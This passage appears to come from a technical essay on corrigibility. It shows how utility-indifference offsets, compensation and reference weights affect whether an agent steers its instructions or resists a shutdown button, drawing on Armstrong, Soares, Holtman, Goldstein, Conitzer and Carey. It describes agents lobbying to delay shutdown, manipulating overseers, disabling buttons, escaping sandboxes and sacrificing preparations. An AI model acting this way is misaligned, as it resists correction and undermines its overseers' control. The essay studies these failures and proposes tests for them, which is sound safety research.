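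To fix this, the agent judges each future by the goal that would be correct in that future. One cake after the answer "cake" then counts as 1, and three deaths after the answer "death" count as 3. *Cake, or death!*, an earlier forum post about the same example, shows that asking has an expected utility of 2, so the agent asks.

The sophisticated form keeps this remedy but supposes that the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. If the agent doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 1/2 each, and it causes three deaths for a utility of 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask, and Armstrong writes that it would willingly give up some utility to get the answer.

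In the mixed-statement form, the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and it learns which is easier to make before it acts. Without further information, it makes three of the easier thing at half weight, for a utility of 1.5. If a reliable source told it that the correct goal is the harder one, it would make one of the harder thing at full weight, for a utility of 1. Since this is lower, the agent would prefer not to be told.

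All these figures give one death under the death goal the same utility as one cake under the cake goal. Let s be the scale of the death goal, with the scale of the cake goal fixed at 1. In the sophisticated form, asking is still worth 1, but causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5·s. When s is below 2/3, causing the deaths is worth less than asking, so the agent stops avoiding the question. The agent would therefore ask if its designer counted deaths in threes, which sets s to 1/3, but not if the designer counted them singly, which sets s to 1.

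| Form | Value of asking or hearing | Value of not doing so | Death scales at which the agent avoids the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1.5 | All except 1/3, where it is indifferent |
| Remedied, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 | None |
| Sophisticated, answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 | Above 2/3 |
| Mixed statement | 1 | 1.5 | All |

(The values in the two middle columns are for s = 1.)

Rescaling doesn't help with the naive form, because an agent that judges everything by its present values can't gain by letting its later self act on different ones. When s falls below 1/3, the agent switches from causing three deaths without asking to baking a cake without asking. Rescaling doesn't help with the mixed statement either, because that statement always leads the agent to whichever task it can do less of, however much each goal counts. In the sophisticated form, a lucky choice of scale makes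 the agent ask its question, so a test in which it asks doesn't show that the designer has fixed the fault.

### Fixing the expected correctness of each goal

In the sophisticated form, the agent knows that the answer will be "cake" but keeps its probabilities at 1/2 until it hears the word. Ordinary beliefs don't work like this. If a rational agent is certain that it will soon be certain of rain, it is already certain of rain. More generally, its present probability equals the average of the probabilities it might have after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each is. Armstrong asks for the same property in beliefs about goals. For every goal u and every action a,

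E[P(u is correct) | a] = P(u is correct),

where the left side is the agent's expectation of the probability it will have later, if it takes action a.

Asking can still move the probability of the cake goal from 1/2 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent thinks the two answers are equally likely. If it knows the answer will be "cake", it must already give the cake goal a probability of 1. It then gets no utility from three deaths, and it bakes one cake whether or not it asks.

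The mixed statement gets past this condition. Cake and death are symmetrical in that example, so the expected probability of each goal is 1/2 whether or not the agent listens. But if cake is in fact easy, hearing that the correct goal is the hard one sends the probability of the cake goal from 1/2 to 0. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on any fact h:

E[P(u is correct | h) | a] = P(u is correct | h).

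If an agent meets this condition and expects to hear that the hard goal is the correct one, it must already give the easy goal a probability of 0. It will make one of the hard-to-make items whether or not it listens, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen.

Armstrong is unsure how to build such an agent. He suspects the condition may be too strong to be useful, and designers may have to restrict the facts it covers. An agent that meets the condition would look for information about its goals only to make better decisions. If a designer gave the agent a separate incentive to learn its goals, it would again have reason to avoid some answers, such as those from someone likely to contradict what it had already learned.

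A commenter on *Cake, or death!* suggested that the puzzle depends on what we include in a possible world. If a world specifies what would happen under each of the agent's strategies, it includes the answer the programmer would give if asked. An agent that knows this answer is then in a "cake" world even if it never asks, and the problem seems to disappear. This illustrates Armstrong's condition that the correct goal must depend on something the agent's choices can't alter. The combined function U doesn't meet this condition, because it uses the instruction that actually arrives, regardless of what led to it.

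*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process riggable if its updates break an algebraic restriction. It shows that an agent with such a process may choose to steer its learning even when this is certain to reduce its reward on every candidate goal. In the workshop example, suppose 10 chairs and 6 tables will be made whatever the owner says, so that the instruction decides only which of them count. The owner is about to ask for tables. The agent can change the request to chairs by making an hour-long telephone call, but then only 9 chairs and 5 tables will be made. This is worse for someone who wants either chairs or tables. But with scales of 1 and no offsets, U rises from 6 to 9, so the agent makes the call.

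An agent may still be able to influence a process that it can't rig, for example by inverting it completely. If the agent swaps the owner's messages, so that "chairs" arrives when the owner meant tables, two equally likely instructions remain equally likely. The agent gains from the swap if the owner tends to ask for whichever piece is harder to make that day. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* favours processes that the agent can't influence at all, but the designer has to define a good deal in advance for these, such as what counts as "asking" and as a "parent" if the agent is to learn by asking a parent.

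### Weights and effort in Goldstein's averaging agent

The agent in Goldstein's draft averages its present and future utility functions. It agrees to switch from paperclips to staples because the new function gives 10 units per staple, while the old one gives 1 per paperclip. Goldstein calls raising the numbers in this way "sweetening". His proposal depends on it, because humans must be able to offer the agent more utility for similar work, perhaps by starting it with a dull utility function. But the agent then has a reason to sweeten its own function. It could spend its time working out how to get 10 units per paperclip, and if only the researchers can make that change, it could manipulate them into making it.

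Goldstein's first remedy is to give less weight to future functions with larger numbers. In his example, keeping the paperclip goal is worth 1,000. Switching is worth 500 by the present function and X by the new one, so with weight λ on the present function the agent is indifferent when

1,000 = λ·500 + (1 − λ)·X.

At 10 units per staple, 500 staples make X = 5,000, and the present function needs a weight of about 0.89. At 100 units per staple, it needs about 0.99.

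This remedy requires the same knowledge as a balancing offset. If the agent turns out to be able to make 1,000 staples at 10 units each, a weight of 0.89 makes switching worth about 1,556, and it again wants to switch. Weights also fail if the new function gives the staples less than 1,000 units in total. Both terms in the average are then below 1,000, so no weight between 0 and 1 makes the agent indifferent. An offset could make up the difference.

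The second remedy penalises effort. The agent uses the average of its present and future functions only for actions that take less than a set amount of effort, which Goldstein suggests measuring by computation. It judges all other actions by its present function alone. Accepting an offer from the researchers takes little effort, so the agent takes into account the greater utility it could attain under the new function. Deceiving them into making the offer takes a lot of effort, so a paperclip-maker would judge that by its present function and prefer to make paperclips.

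Goldstein admits that this leaves room for "low grade manipulation", in which the agent takes many easy and seemingly innocent actions that each make a sweeter function slightly more likely. He would combine the two remedies so that changing the function is never worth even a small effort. He also notes that many easy actions can add up to a lot of effort, and that an agent which judges each step separately may value the steps differently from the whole plan. One possible repair is to compare the plan's total effort with a total allowance. The remedy fails if the agent can change its own function with little effort, and manipulation may also take little effort for a skilled persuader. The effort threshold therefore has the same weakness as the safe band for c_high, which narrows as the agent gets better at persuasion.

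### Building a pull toward shutdown on purpose

A pull toward one instruction may be acceptable if it is the right instruction. Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem omits the usual requirement that agents never try to cause their own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown could be desirable if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building agents whose only final goal is to shut down. The designers put obstacles in the way and remove them once the agent has done useful work. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a capable hacker could open, and offer the agent access in exchange for completing tasks. An agent that can't hack would then do the tasks to get access. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down before using the skill for anything worse.

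An agent with one final goal needs no relative scale or offset. Goldstein and Robinson think such an agent would be considerably easier to train than one with the exact weighting that indifference to the button requires. A reward for pressing the button might be enough, whereas an indifferent agent needs two quantities to be equal and stay equal. They also argue that success ends any further scheming, because an agent that has shut down does nothing more, while one that wants a thousand paperclips may go on counting them forever in case it has made a mistake.

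The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised against a large c_high, is that the agent will manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson divide this into two worries, that the agent will cause harm and that people will switch it off so often that it is of little use. They reply that both are problems with the obstacles, and that designers can learn from failures because the agent fails by shutting down. If an agent meant to produce cute animal pictures produces disturbing ones to get switched off, the designers can change the next version's surroundings so that working serves it better than misbehaving. They suggest a slow shutdown, which would first reduce the agent's computing power until it could no longer manipulate anyone.

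This reply works only if useful work remains the agent's most reliable route to shutdown, because the agent has no other goal that would make it mind causing damage. Suppose the workshop's owner promises to switch the agent off after it delivers ten chairs. The agent thinks this would get it switched off with probability 0.95, and that starting a fire would do so with probability 0.8, so it makes the chairs. If its trust in the promise falls to 0.7, it starts the fire. Learning from failure is reasonable when the failure is a disturbing picture, but it is a poor plan when the first failure could burn down the workshop. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using these agents mainly to test the development process and later deploying agents with other goals, but the deployed agents would then lack the protection that the goal of being shut down provides.

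*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a version in which the agent's primary goal is to shut down and its secondary goal is to do useful work. The agent runs in a weak sandbox (a restricted environment meant to contain it) inside a strong one. Any dangerous ability should let the agent escape the weak sandbox, and it would then immediately find a shutdown button. For instance, a single visit to a particular website could count as an escape, so an agent with unrestricted web access would shut down at once.

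Conitzer lists many ways this could go wrong. The agent might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first create other AIs to make sure it stays off. It might spend its time looking for a way out instead of working. He expects that designers can make it best for the agent to give up the search after a short while. That is harder if shutdown has absolute priority over work (in effect, an infinite scale), because any further chance of escape, however small, then outweighs any amount of useful work. People might also come to depend on the agent before it finds a way out years later.

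Conitzer also sets out assumptions under which the design would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before building anything stronger, that AI must escape and press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop. Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong, and worries that developers would respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again instead of stopping.

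Training might also fail to give the agent the intended motivation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose designers want it to shut down, but which confuses reward with value, treating useful steps toward a goal as rewarding in themselves. Such an agent gets a little reward for each step toward shutting down, so it may have a reason to stay on and keep taking steps, because shutting down would end those rewards.

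## Setting the offsets so that the agent does not steer the instruction

A designer who wants to keep the workshop agent from steering the owner's instruction has to close the gap between the two branches and keep it closed. Changing a scale would also change how the agent divides its preparation, so the offsets are the natural constants to adjust. The simplest remedy is to choose a single number in advance. The others use a rule to calculate it.

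### An offset chosen in advance

If a workshop can finish 10 chairs or 6 tables and both scales are 1, an offset of 4 on tables gives both goals the same maximum utility, as a c_high of 10 did in the shutdown example.

The balance lasts only until the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. Staying on is now worth much more to it, while shutting down is worth the same as before, so it has a reason to protect itself from the button. A setback has the opposite effect, because the agent can escape the loss by getting someone to press the button. The same thing happens in the workshop:

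| What has happened | Chairs attainable | Tables attainable | Gap with a fixed table offset of 4 | Offset that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| The chair saw breaks | 5 | 6 | −5 | −1 |
| Extra chair timber arrives | 15 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step, the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby. Without lobbying, the public will press a button at the end of step 6 to stop petrol car production. Each lobbying action moves the press 0.6 of a step earlier or later. A petrol car is worth 2 before the press and −2 after it, and an electric car is always worth 1. With these values, the agent lobbies for a later press.

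Raising the post-press value of an electric car to exactly 2 stops the lobbying, because the agent can then earn 20 units per step both before and after the press. At a value of 1.5, the agent lobbies for five steps and delays the press to the end of step 9. At 2.5, it lobbies to bring the press forward to the end of step 5.

The designers could choose the number later, when they know more about the agent's prospects. But Holtman points out that if people settle it only when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby them about it.

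### Compensation that follows the agent's prospects

The agent can calculate the offset itself. Treat chairs as the default, and let x stand for everything the agent has done so far. Then set b_C to 0 and

b_T(x) = a_C·m_C(x) − a_T·m_T(x).

If the owner asks for tables, this compensation subtracts the value of the tables the agent expects to make and adds the value of the chairs it would have made. The last column of the table above shows how the compensation changes with the agent's luck.

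Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed an early version. He imagined people guarding an AI whose motives they don't fully understand, with a finger on a detonator. An AI that minds being blown up has a reason to seize the detonator before it does anything else. Armstrong wanted to remove that reason without having to understand the AI's utility function, u. Let X be an event with two results, 1 and 0, where 1 will almost certainly set off the explosives. Group together all the possible worlds that have the same history up to X. Within a group, let U₁ be the average utility of the worlds where X = 1, and U₀ the average where X = 0. The adjusted function v is

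v = u − U₁ + U₀ where X = 1, and v = u everywhere else.

Both kinds of world then have the average U₀, so the agent gains nothing by changing the probability of X.

Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement for X because its probability would stay constant. He also worried that if an agent became certain of the result in advance, one of the two averages would be zero divided by zero, which could cause errors. An owner's request lacks these advantages, since the agent can predict and influence it. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) later extended the idea to changes of goal and policy. It proposed that the agent receive the difference between the values it expects before and after the change.

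Soares and colleagues applied compensation to the shutdown button. Their agent gets its normal utility, U_N, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets the shutdown utility, U_S, plus a correction that depends on its first action, a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term removes the agent's reason to prevent a press, and the second removes its reason to cause one. The correction doesn't depend on the agent's second action, so it can't affect which second action is best. After a press, the agent therefore acts as if U_S were its only goal (Theorem 3 in the paper).

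Its first action follows from two lines of algebra:

E[U | no press; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

E[U | press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

Both branches have the same expected utility, so the probability of a press doesn't affect their average. The agent chooses its first action to maximize expected normal utility given no press. It won't accept even a tiny loss of that utility to make a press more or less likely (Theorem 4). Until it sees whether someone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal and is certain nobody will press the button (Theorem 5).

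The agent doesn't need any false beliefs to act this way. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an agent that gets a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads. It will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward. It bets as if heads were impossible, although it may know the coin is fair.

Holtman added a similar correction to his factory agent, calculated when the button is pressed. He tried lobbying powers from 0.2 to 5 steps per action. In every run, the agent built petrol cars for six steps, then electric cars, and never lobbied.

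### Why the agent stops preparing for the other instruction

An agent that acts as if the owner will never ask for tables has no reason to prepare for them. In the hundred-hour workshop, it spends all 100 hours on chairs, so an owner who asks for tables gets none.

The agent will also destroy existing preparations. Suppose the workshop could finish 10 chairs or 6 tables, and burning the table jigs for heat would save enough time to make another hundredth of a chair. With the jigs, the table branch is worth 6 plus a compensation of 4. Without them, the agent can make no tables, but the compensation rises to 10.01. Burning the jigs raises the value of both branches from 10 to 10.01, so the agent burns them.

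A larger scale for tables doesn't help. If each table counted as much as a million chairs, the table branch would be worth 6,000,000 plus a compensation of 10 − 6,000,000, which is still 10. Soares and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that the agent accepts an arbitrarily large loss to the other goal for any gain to the default goal, however small. The relative scale determined how the agent split its day when it couldn't reach the owner, but here it has no effect before the instruction arrives.

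For a shutdown button, this could be dangerous. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines respond to the button would take any extra effort, the agent won't do it. They trace the problem to a conflict between two of their own requirements, because an agent that does exactly what is best for its normal goal until the button is pressed can't also sacrifice some of that goal to keep itself easy to shut down.

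Arbital's *Utility indifference* traces this fault to the minus sign in front of the second goal. If the agent recalculates its compensation as it goes along without having planned to, it will disapprove of its own future choices. If it takes the recalculation into account from the start, it expects any harm it does to the second goal to increase its compensation.

In Holtman's simulations, the resulting investments can be odd. The agent can stop production for one step to improve its electric assembly line. It refuses if the improved line would build 15 or 20 electric cars per step, although either would be a large gain after the button press. It accepts at 25, because 25 electric cars are worth more than 10 petrol cars even if nobody ever presses the button. It is also willing to spend step 6 improving the petrol line, just before the button press makes that line useless.

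In another run, a physical process will disable the electric line at step 10 unless the agent gives up one car at step 3. The agent doesn't do this, and it stands idle from step 10 on. Holtman fixes this by adding a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent's prospects under the second goal fall below a set minimum. The penalty also applies in the imagined future without a press that the agent uses to calculate its compensation, so the timing of the press doesn't affect the penalty, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to lobby. With the penalty, the agent gives up the car and saves the electric line.

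Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90% of the compensation, so that it would care slightly about what happens after the button press. The agent then avoided building a second petrol line that nobody could stop, but it also went back to lobbying a little.

The penalty is the better fix, but it only guarantees a minimum. Once the agent is sure of making, say, two tables, it will again sacrifice any number of further tables for a small gain in chairs. Holtman proves that, given some conditions on the agent's surroundings, the agent obeys the button and, until it is pressed, pursues its normal goal with the penalty included. He doesn't prove that the machines the agent builds will obey the button too. None of his simulated agents has a reason to make an engine-only production line stoppable, and he assumes that advanced agents will have their own reasons to keep control of what they build.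 The simulated agent also predicts its small world perfectly, so the simulations don't show how an agent would act if it estimated its own prospects poorly.

### Managing the news

The correction f(a₁) has a second drawback. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 units of normal utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the coin, for an expected utility of 5, or build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. Since f(a₁) makes the press branch worth the same amount, the agent values the arm at 10 and builds it.

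The arm doesn't make heads more likely. It only ensures that when the agent is unlucky, it is in the branch where it receives compensation. The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of reasoning "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people will press the button for it. If people tend to shut it down after what it regards as good news, it has a reason to change their habit.

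Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help. The agent would evaluate how well it would have done if the coin had landed as it did and nobody had pressed the button, rather than how well it does in the cases where nobody presses it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this replaces conditioning on "no press" with do(no press), which means that we set the button to "not pressed" directly in the agent's causal model and leave unchanged everything that doesn't depend on the button. The coin still lands tails half the time, so the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent has no reason to build the arm, and won't if building it lowers its utility at all.

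In the workshop, the agent can get the same result by calculating the compensation from the situation when the instruction arrives. Suppose the owner comes in at noon and asks for tables. The agent works out how many chairs it could still have made from that point, and how many tables it can make now. If the saw broke at eleven, the first figure is 5, and the compensation makes the table branch worth 5 as well. The agent can no longer make up for a bad morning by getting the owner to ask for tables. But it still won't make a ten-minute detour for timber that would also suit tables, because the detour would leave it time for fewer chairs and it expects compensation for any shortage of tables.

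Armstrong and O'Rourke instead use counterfactuals to change which event determines the reward. In their example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and it later sells drinks to anyone with a wristband. Guests appear to be in their true age group two-thirds of the time. Humans check 1% of guests, and the robot loses a point for each mistake they find. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young raises the expected penalty by about 0.003 points but allows a sale worth about one point, so the robot gives everyone a wristband.

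Armstrong and O'Rourke propose rewarding the sale according to whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot always checked identity cards. The robot can't change that, and it now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. But the actual wristband no longer determines the reward. They say this doesn't suit people who want to control the agent through the event itself. A workshop agent built this way would make what the owner would have asked for if the agent had followed some default policy, even if the owner actually asked for something else.

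### Fixed reference weights

With history-dependent compensation, both branches are worth a_C·m_C(x), which leaves out tables altogether. We can include them by choosing a different common total. Let the designer pick a fixed weight q_i for each instruction, with the weights adding up to 1, and define

W(x) = Σ q_i·a_i·m_i(x).

Each instruction then gets the offset that brings its branch to this total:

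b_i(x) = W(x) − a_i·m_i(x).

Before the instruction arrives, the agent's expected utility is

E[U | x] = Σ p_i(x)·(a_i·m_i(x) + b_i(x)) = Σ p_i(x)·W(x) = W(x),

because the real probabilities p_i(x) add up to 1. They drop out even when the agent's actions change them, so a telephone call that only changes the owner's mind is worth nothing. Once the instruction arrives, the offset is fixed and the agent maximises the goal it was given.

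The agent now prepares exactly as it would if it couldn't influence the owner and believed the probabilities were q_i. It also no longer has an incentive to make the owner predictable and then specialise, which it would still have with a fixed offset.

Suppose the weights are 1/2 each and the workshop could again finish 10 chairs or 6 tables. Offsets of −2 for chairs and 2 for tables make both branches worth 8. Burning the table jigs for a hundredth of a chair would lower the total to about 5, so the agent keeps them. It would burn them only if that yielded more than six extra chairs. History-dependent compensation is the special case where the weight on chairs is 1 and the weight on tables is 0.

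The relative scale matters again, but only through the product q_i·a_i. Doubling the weight on tables relative to chairs has the same effect on preparation as doubling their relative scale. So the designer still has to decide how many chairs a table is worth. For a shutdown goal, this means deciding how much useful work the agent should give up to stay easy to stop. Soares and colleagues warn against having the agent preserve its ability to shut down "at all costs", since it might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that ability.

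Steering no longer pays, but the agent also can't use what it knows about the owner. In the hundred-hour workshop with equal scales:

| Weight on chairs | Real probability of chairs | Hours on chairs / tables | Average pieces ready of the kind requested | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 1/2 | 0.9 | 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 99 / 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
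| 0.9 | 1/2 | 99 / 1 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 100 / 0 | 5.0 | 7.1 |

Other people can exploit this. Suppose a supplier offers the agent enough timber for two extra chairs if the owner asks for chairs, in return for enough timber for one table if the owner asks for tables. With weights of 1/2, the deal raises W by half a unit, so the agent accepts. But if the owner asks for tables nine times in ten, the workshop loses an average of 0.7 of a piece per deal.

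The designer could limit the damage by using the counterfactual from the concert robot, but only to set the weights. q_C would then be the probability that the owner would ask for chairs if the agent never picked up the telephone. Telephoning can't change that probability, which is usually a better guide to the day's work than 1/2. The agent still pursues whichever goal the owner actually asks for. But the designer has to specify the default behaviour and find a good forecast of what the owner would ask for under it.

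Fixed weights must be combined with the causal calculation. Arbital describes an agent that gives fixed weights of 0.75 to its normal goal and 0.25 to shutdown, but evaluates each branch by ordinary conditioning. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the shutdown button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every case where the button is not pressed, so the agent acts as if it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%. It would also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

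According to Arbital, Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor looked for a way to let the weights match the real probabilities. The agent would treat the probability of a press as fixed and choose an action that is both best given that probability and produces it. With ordinary conditioning, there may be no such action. If the agent treats the probability of a press as 10%, it wants to press the button when the asteroid hits, which makes a press 99% likely. If it treats the probability as 99%, it wants to press when the asteroid misses, which makes a press 1% likely. Olah and Taylor therefore used the do() calculation. According to Arbital, this might fail too, because the agent ignores real correlations between the button and everything else, and may give the actual world almost no probability.

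All of these compensations also depend on estimates, which the agent may be able to influence. Suppose the owner asks for tables and the agent makes six. With weights of 1/2 and an estimate that it could have made 10 chairs, it gets 8 units. If it could raise the estimate to 20 chairs, it would get 13. So the estimates have to come from something the agent can't tamper with. Armstrong saw a related difficulty in 2010. His method requires someone to sort possible worlds by their history, and he thought an AI would do this much better than people, but that leaving it to the AI could be dangerous.

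### When influence pays for another reason

Compensation closes the gap, but no offset in this section stops the agent from taking an action that influences the owner when that action is also useful for another reason. For example, if the agent gets a discount on timber by ringing the owner, it will ring, and the owner may change their mind as a result.

In one set of runs, Holtman let his corrected agent press the button or disable it, and either action multiplied that step's production by a set factor. At a factor of 0.99, the agent left the button alone. At exactly 1, it was indifferent between pressing, disabling and doing neither. At 1.01, it always did one or the other. A 1% gain in a single step was enough to make the agent interfere with the button, because the compensation had removed every reason not to.

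The agent may even give up its compensation in exchange for something it values. When Holtman offered it petrol cars to delete the compensation from its reward function, it refused four cars but accepted six, and afterwards it lobbied to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it required just over 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that a very large penalty might lead the agent to build elaborate defences against meteorites, or to give in to anyone who threatens to tamper with its reward function, even if the threat isn't very credible.

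*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a similar example in which the designers made a mistake in the AI's goal. The AI can reach its main task by passing a shutdown button or by going around it. Its reward for shutting down equals the reward it expects once it reaches the button. If going around very slightly lowers its reward, it passes the button, and people can get an average of 0.9 units by shutting it down. If going around very slightly raises its reward, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, it avoids the button. A faulty AI then causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, and no human strategy gives a positive average.

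Carey thinks exact indifference doesn't solve this, because it often leaves the agent's choice undefined. If the agent let a human decide whenever it was indifferent, it would lose most of its usefulness, because an agent with perfect compensation is indifferent every time it could shut down and would have to keep asking.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask when compensation actually keeps people in control. In their terms, a person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. They want an agent that keeps people vigilant, shuts down fully on request, and can always be shut down without making people worse off than a neutral baseline. They prove two results:

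| | Compensation by ordinary conditioning | Causal version, with an intervention on the request |
|---|---|---|
| People stay vigilant | Assumed | Assumed |
| Shutting down is harmless | Assumed for everything the agent might do | Assumed for the behaviour it finds best |
| Obedience is possible | Must remain possible whatever the agent does first to serve its normal goal | Must be possible for at least one course of action |
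| Both requests have some chance of arising | Required | Not required |
| What the agent then does | Obeys the shutdown requests that actually arise | Would also obey a request that its own behaviour had ruled out |

The causal version adds the expected normal utility under do(no request) to the expected shutdown utility under do(request), which amounts to equal reference weights. It needs weaker assumptions about obedience because the agent has a reason to keep shutdown possible. The scale of the shutdown goal still matters because the penalty for failing to shut down must be large enough.

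The result depends mainly on the assumption about vigilance, and Carey and Everitt give an example where that assumption fails. A person wants the agent to shut down in half of all cases, and asks for this whenever they want it, unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation adds to the agent's score on its normal goal and may stop the person from asking. Under both methods, the agent manipulates the person and then does whatever the person says. The person's average utility is −1/4, below the neutral level of 0. The person loses control even though the agent isn't trying to change the request.

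Holtman's practical advice is to make interference difficult. He suggests a control centre that keeps sending the agent signed permission to continue, so that people can stop the agent by ending the messages. To disable this stop button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. This protects the button well, but it is a weaker defence against an agent that persuades people by telephone, because calls are easy to make and many have legitimate benefits.

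### Testing for each failure

A designer can find most of these faults by watching the agent's choices, without reading its code. To test for a fixed offset, the designer can balance the branches and give the agent a way to influence the owner that takes little work, then break the saw in one trial and deliver extra chair timber in another. An agent with working compensation won't give up any work for influence in either trial, but one whose offset doesn't adjust will start to steer the owner toward tables after the breakage and toward chairs after the delivery.

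We can test for lost preparation by offering the agent a hundredth of a chair in exchange for the table jigs. If it accepts, we double the scale of tables and repeat the offer. An agent with reference weights will refuse at some scale, but one whose compensation ignores tables will accept every time. Testing only large sacrifices of chairs could miss this fault, because a sensible agent would refuse many of those too.

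An agent can manage the news only if the instruction is linked to luck. To test for this behavior, the designer can tell the agent that its chair timber has a 50% chance of arriving, and that it can pay a messenger to persuade the owner to ask for tables if the timber doesn't come. If the workshop could make 10 chairs with the timber and 2 without it, an agent that conditions in the ordinary way values the messenger's service at up to 4 chairs, while an agent that uses the causal calculation won't pay anything. The designer should also test the reverse case, in which a messenger already brings a request for tables whenever the timber arrives, and see whether the agent pays to stop him.

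With reference weights, the agent's preparation should not depend on news about the owner. A designer can test this by telling the agent that the owner is now 90% likely to want chairs and checking that it still divides its hours as before. If the division changes, the agent is using the real probabilities again and may have a reason to steer the instruction. If the designer has deliberately tied the weights to a forecast, the hours should change with that forecast but not with the agent's own telephone calls. The designer can then use bets to check whether the weights are sensible. With equal scales and weights of 1/2, the agent will give up one table in the table branch for anything more than one chair in the chair branch. If the owner rarely asks for chairs, this trade gives chairs too much weight.

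To test for influence as a side effect, the designer can attach a small benefit to the call itself, such as a 1% discount on timber. The agent will probably ring the owner even if it has passed every other test. The designer should then penalize the agent for each call and raise the penalty until the calls stop. The workshop needs a penalty of that size on calls that bring this benefit, and the designer has to repeat the test whenever the agent finds a new use for the telephone.

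## Whether any relative scale is correct, and what moral theories teach

Reference weights can stop the workshop agent from steering its owner, but the designer still has to decide how many chairs a table is worth. Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how to act while unsure which moral theory is true. For example, total utilitarianism ranks actions by how much happiness they produce, and a rights-based theory ranks them by how seriously they violate rights. Neither theory includes a rate for converting between happiness and rights violations.

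### Choosing between options under moral uncertainty

The best-known proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A theory's choiceworthiness function, CW_i, gives each option a number for the strength of the reasons in its favour according to that theory. A person's credence in the theory, c_i, is the probability they give to its being true. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

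Σ c_i·CW_i(A).

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kate, who has 80% credence in common-sense views about how to spend her money and 20% credence in Peter Singer's view that she has a strong obligation to give much of it to relieve extreme poverty. If she weights what is at stake on each view by her credence in it, she should give the money away if the choice matters more than four times as much on Singer's view as on the common-sense view, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

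"Four times as much" is an intertheoretic comparison, meaning a comparison of how much is at stake according to one moral theory with how much is at stake according to another. Kate can't get it from the two theories' rankings of options and gambles. Each ranking leaves the unit and zero of its own function open, just as the workshop agent's preferences do for a single goal. If we write these constants explicitly, Kate maximises

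Σ c_i·(a_i·CW_i(A) + b_i).

This has the same form as the agent's expected utility before the instruction arrives, with credences in place of the probabilities of instructions and choiceworthiness in place of attainable utility. A designer might therefore be able to use an account of what makes Kate's a_i correct to set the scales of chairs and tables.

### Scepticism about comparisons

Some philosophers think such comparisons are always or nearly always meaningless. Their most general argument assumes that a moral theory is only a ranking of options and gambles. Such a ranking does not fix a unit, so there would be no fact about whether one theory's unit is larger than another's.

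Sceptics also point to pairs of very similar theories that seem impossible to compare. Prioritarians care about well-being, as utilitarians do, but give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Neither theory's ranking of options settles whether prioritarians think helping the badly off matters more than utilitarians suppose, or helping the well off matters less.

In other cases the obvious comparison leads to strange results. Brian Hedden considers a person who could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If a unit of average happiness counts the same as a unit of total happiness, this person should do it unless they are more than 99.9999999916% confident that only the average matters. Hedden argues that changing the units doesn't help, because one theory will still dominate for small increases in population and the other for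 large ones.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are easy, and that difficult cases can't show that comparisons are never possible. If two utilitarians disagree only about whether animals count, saving a human life clearly seems to matter equally on both views. People also understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous, even though it compares her old moral outlook with her new one. An argument that rules out every comparison would rule out these too.

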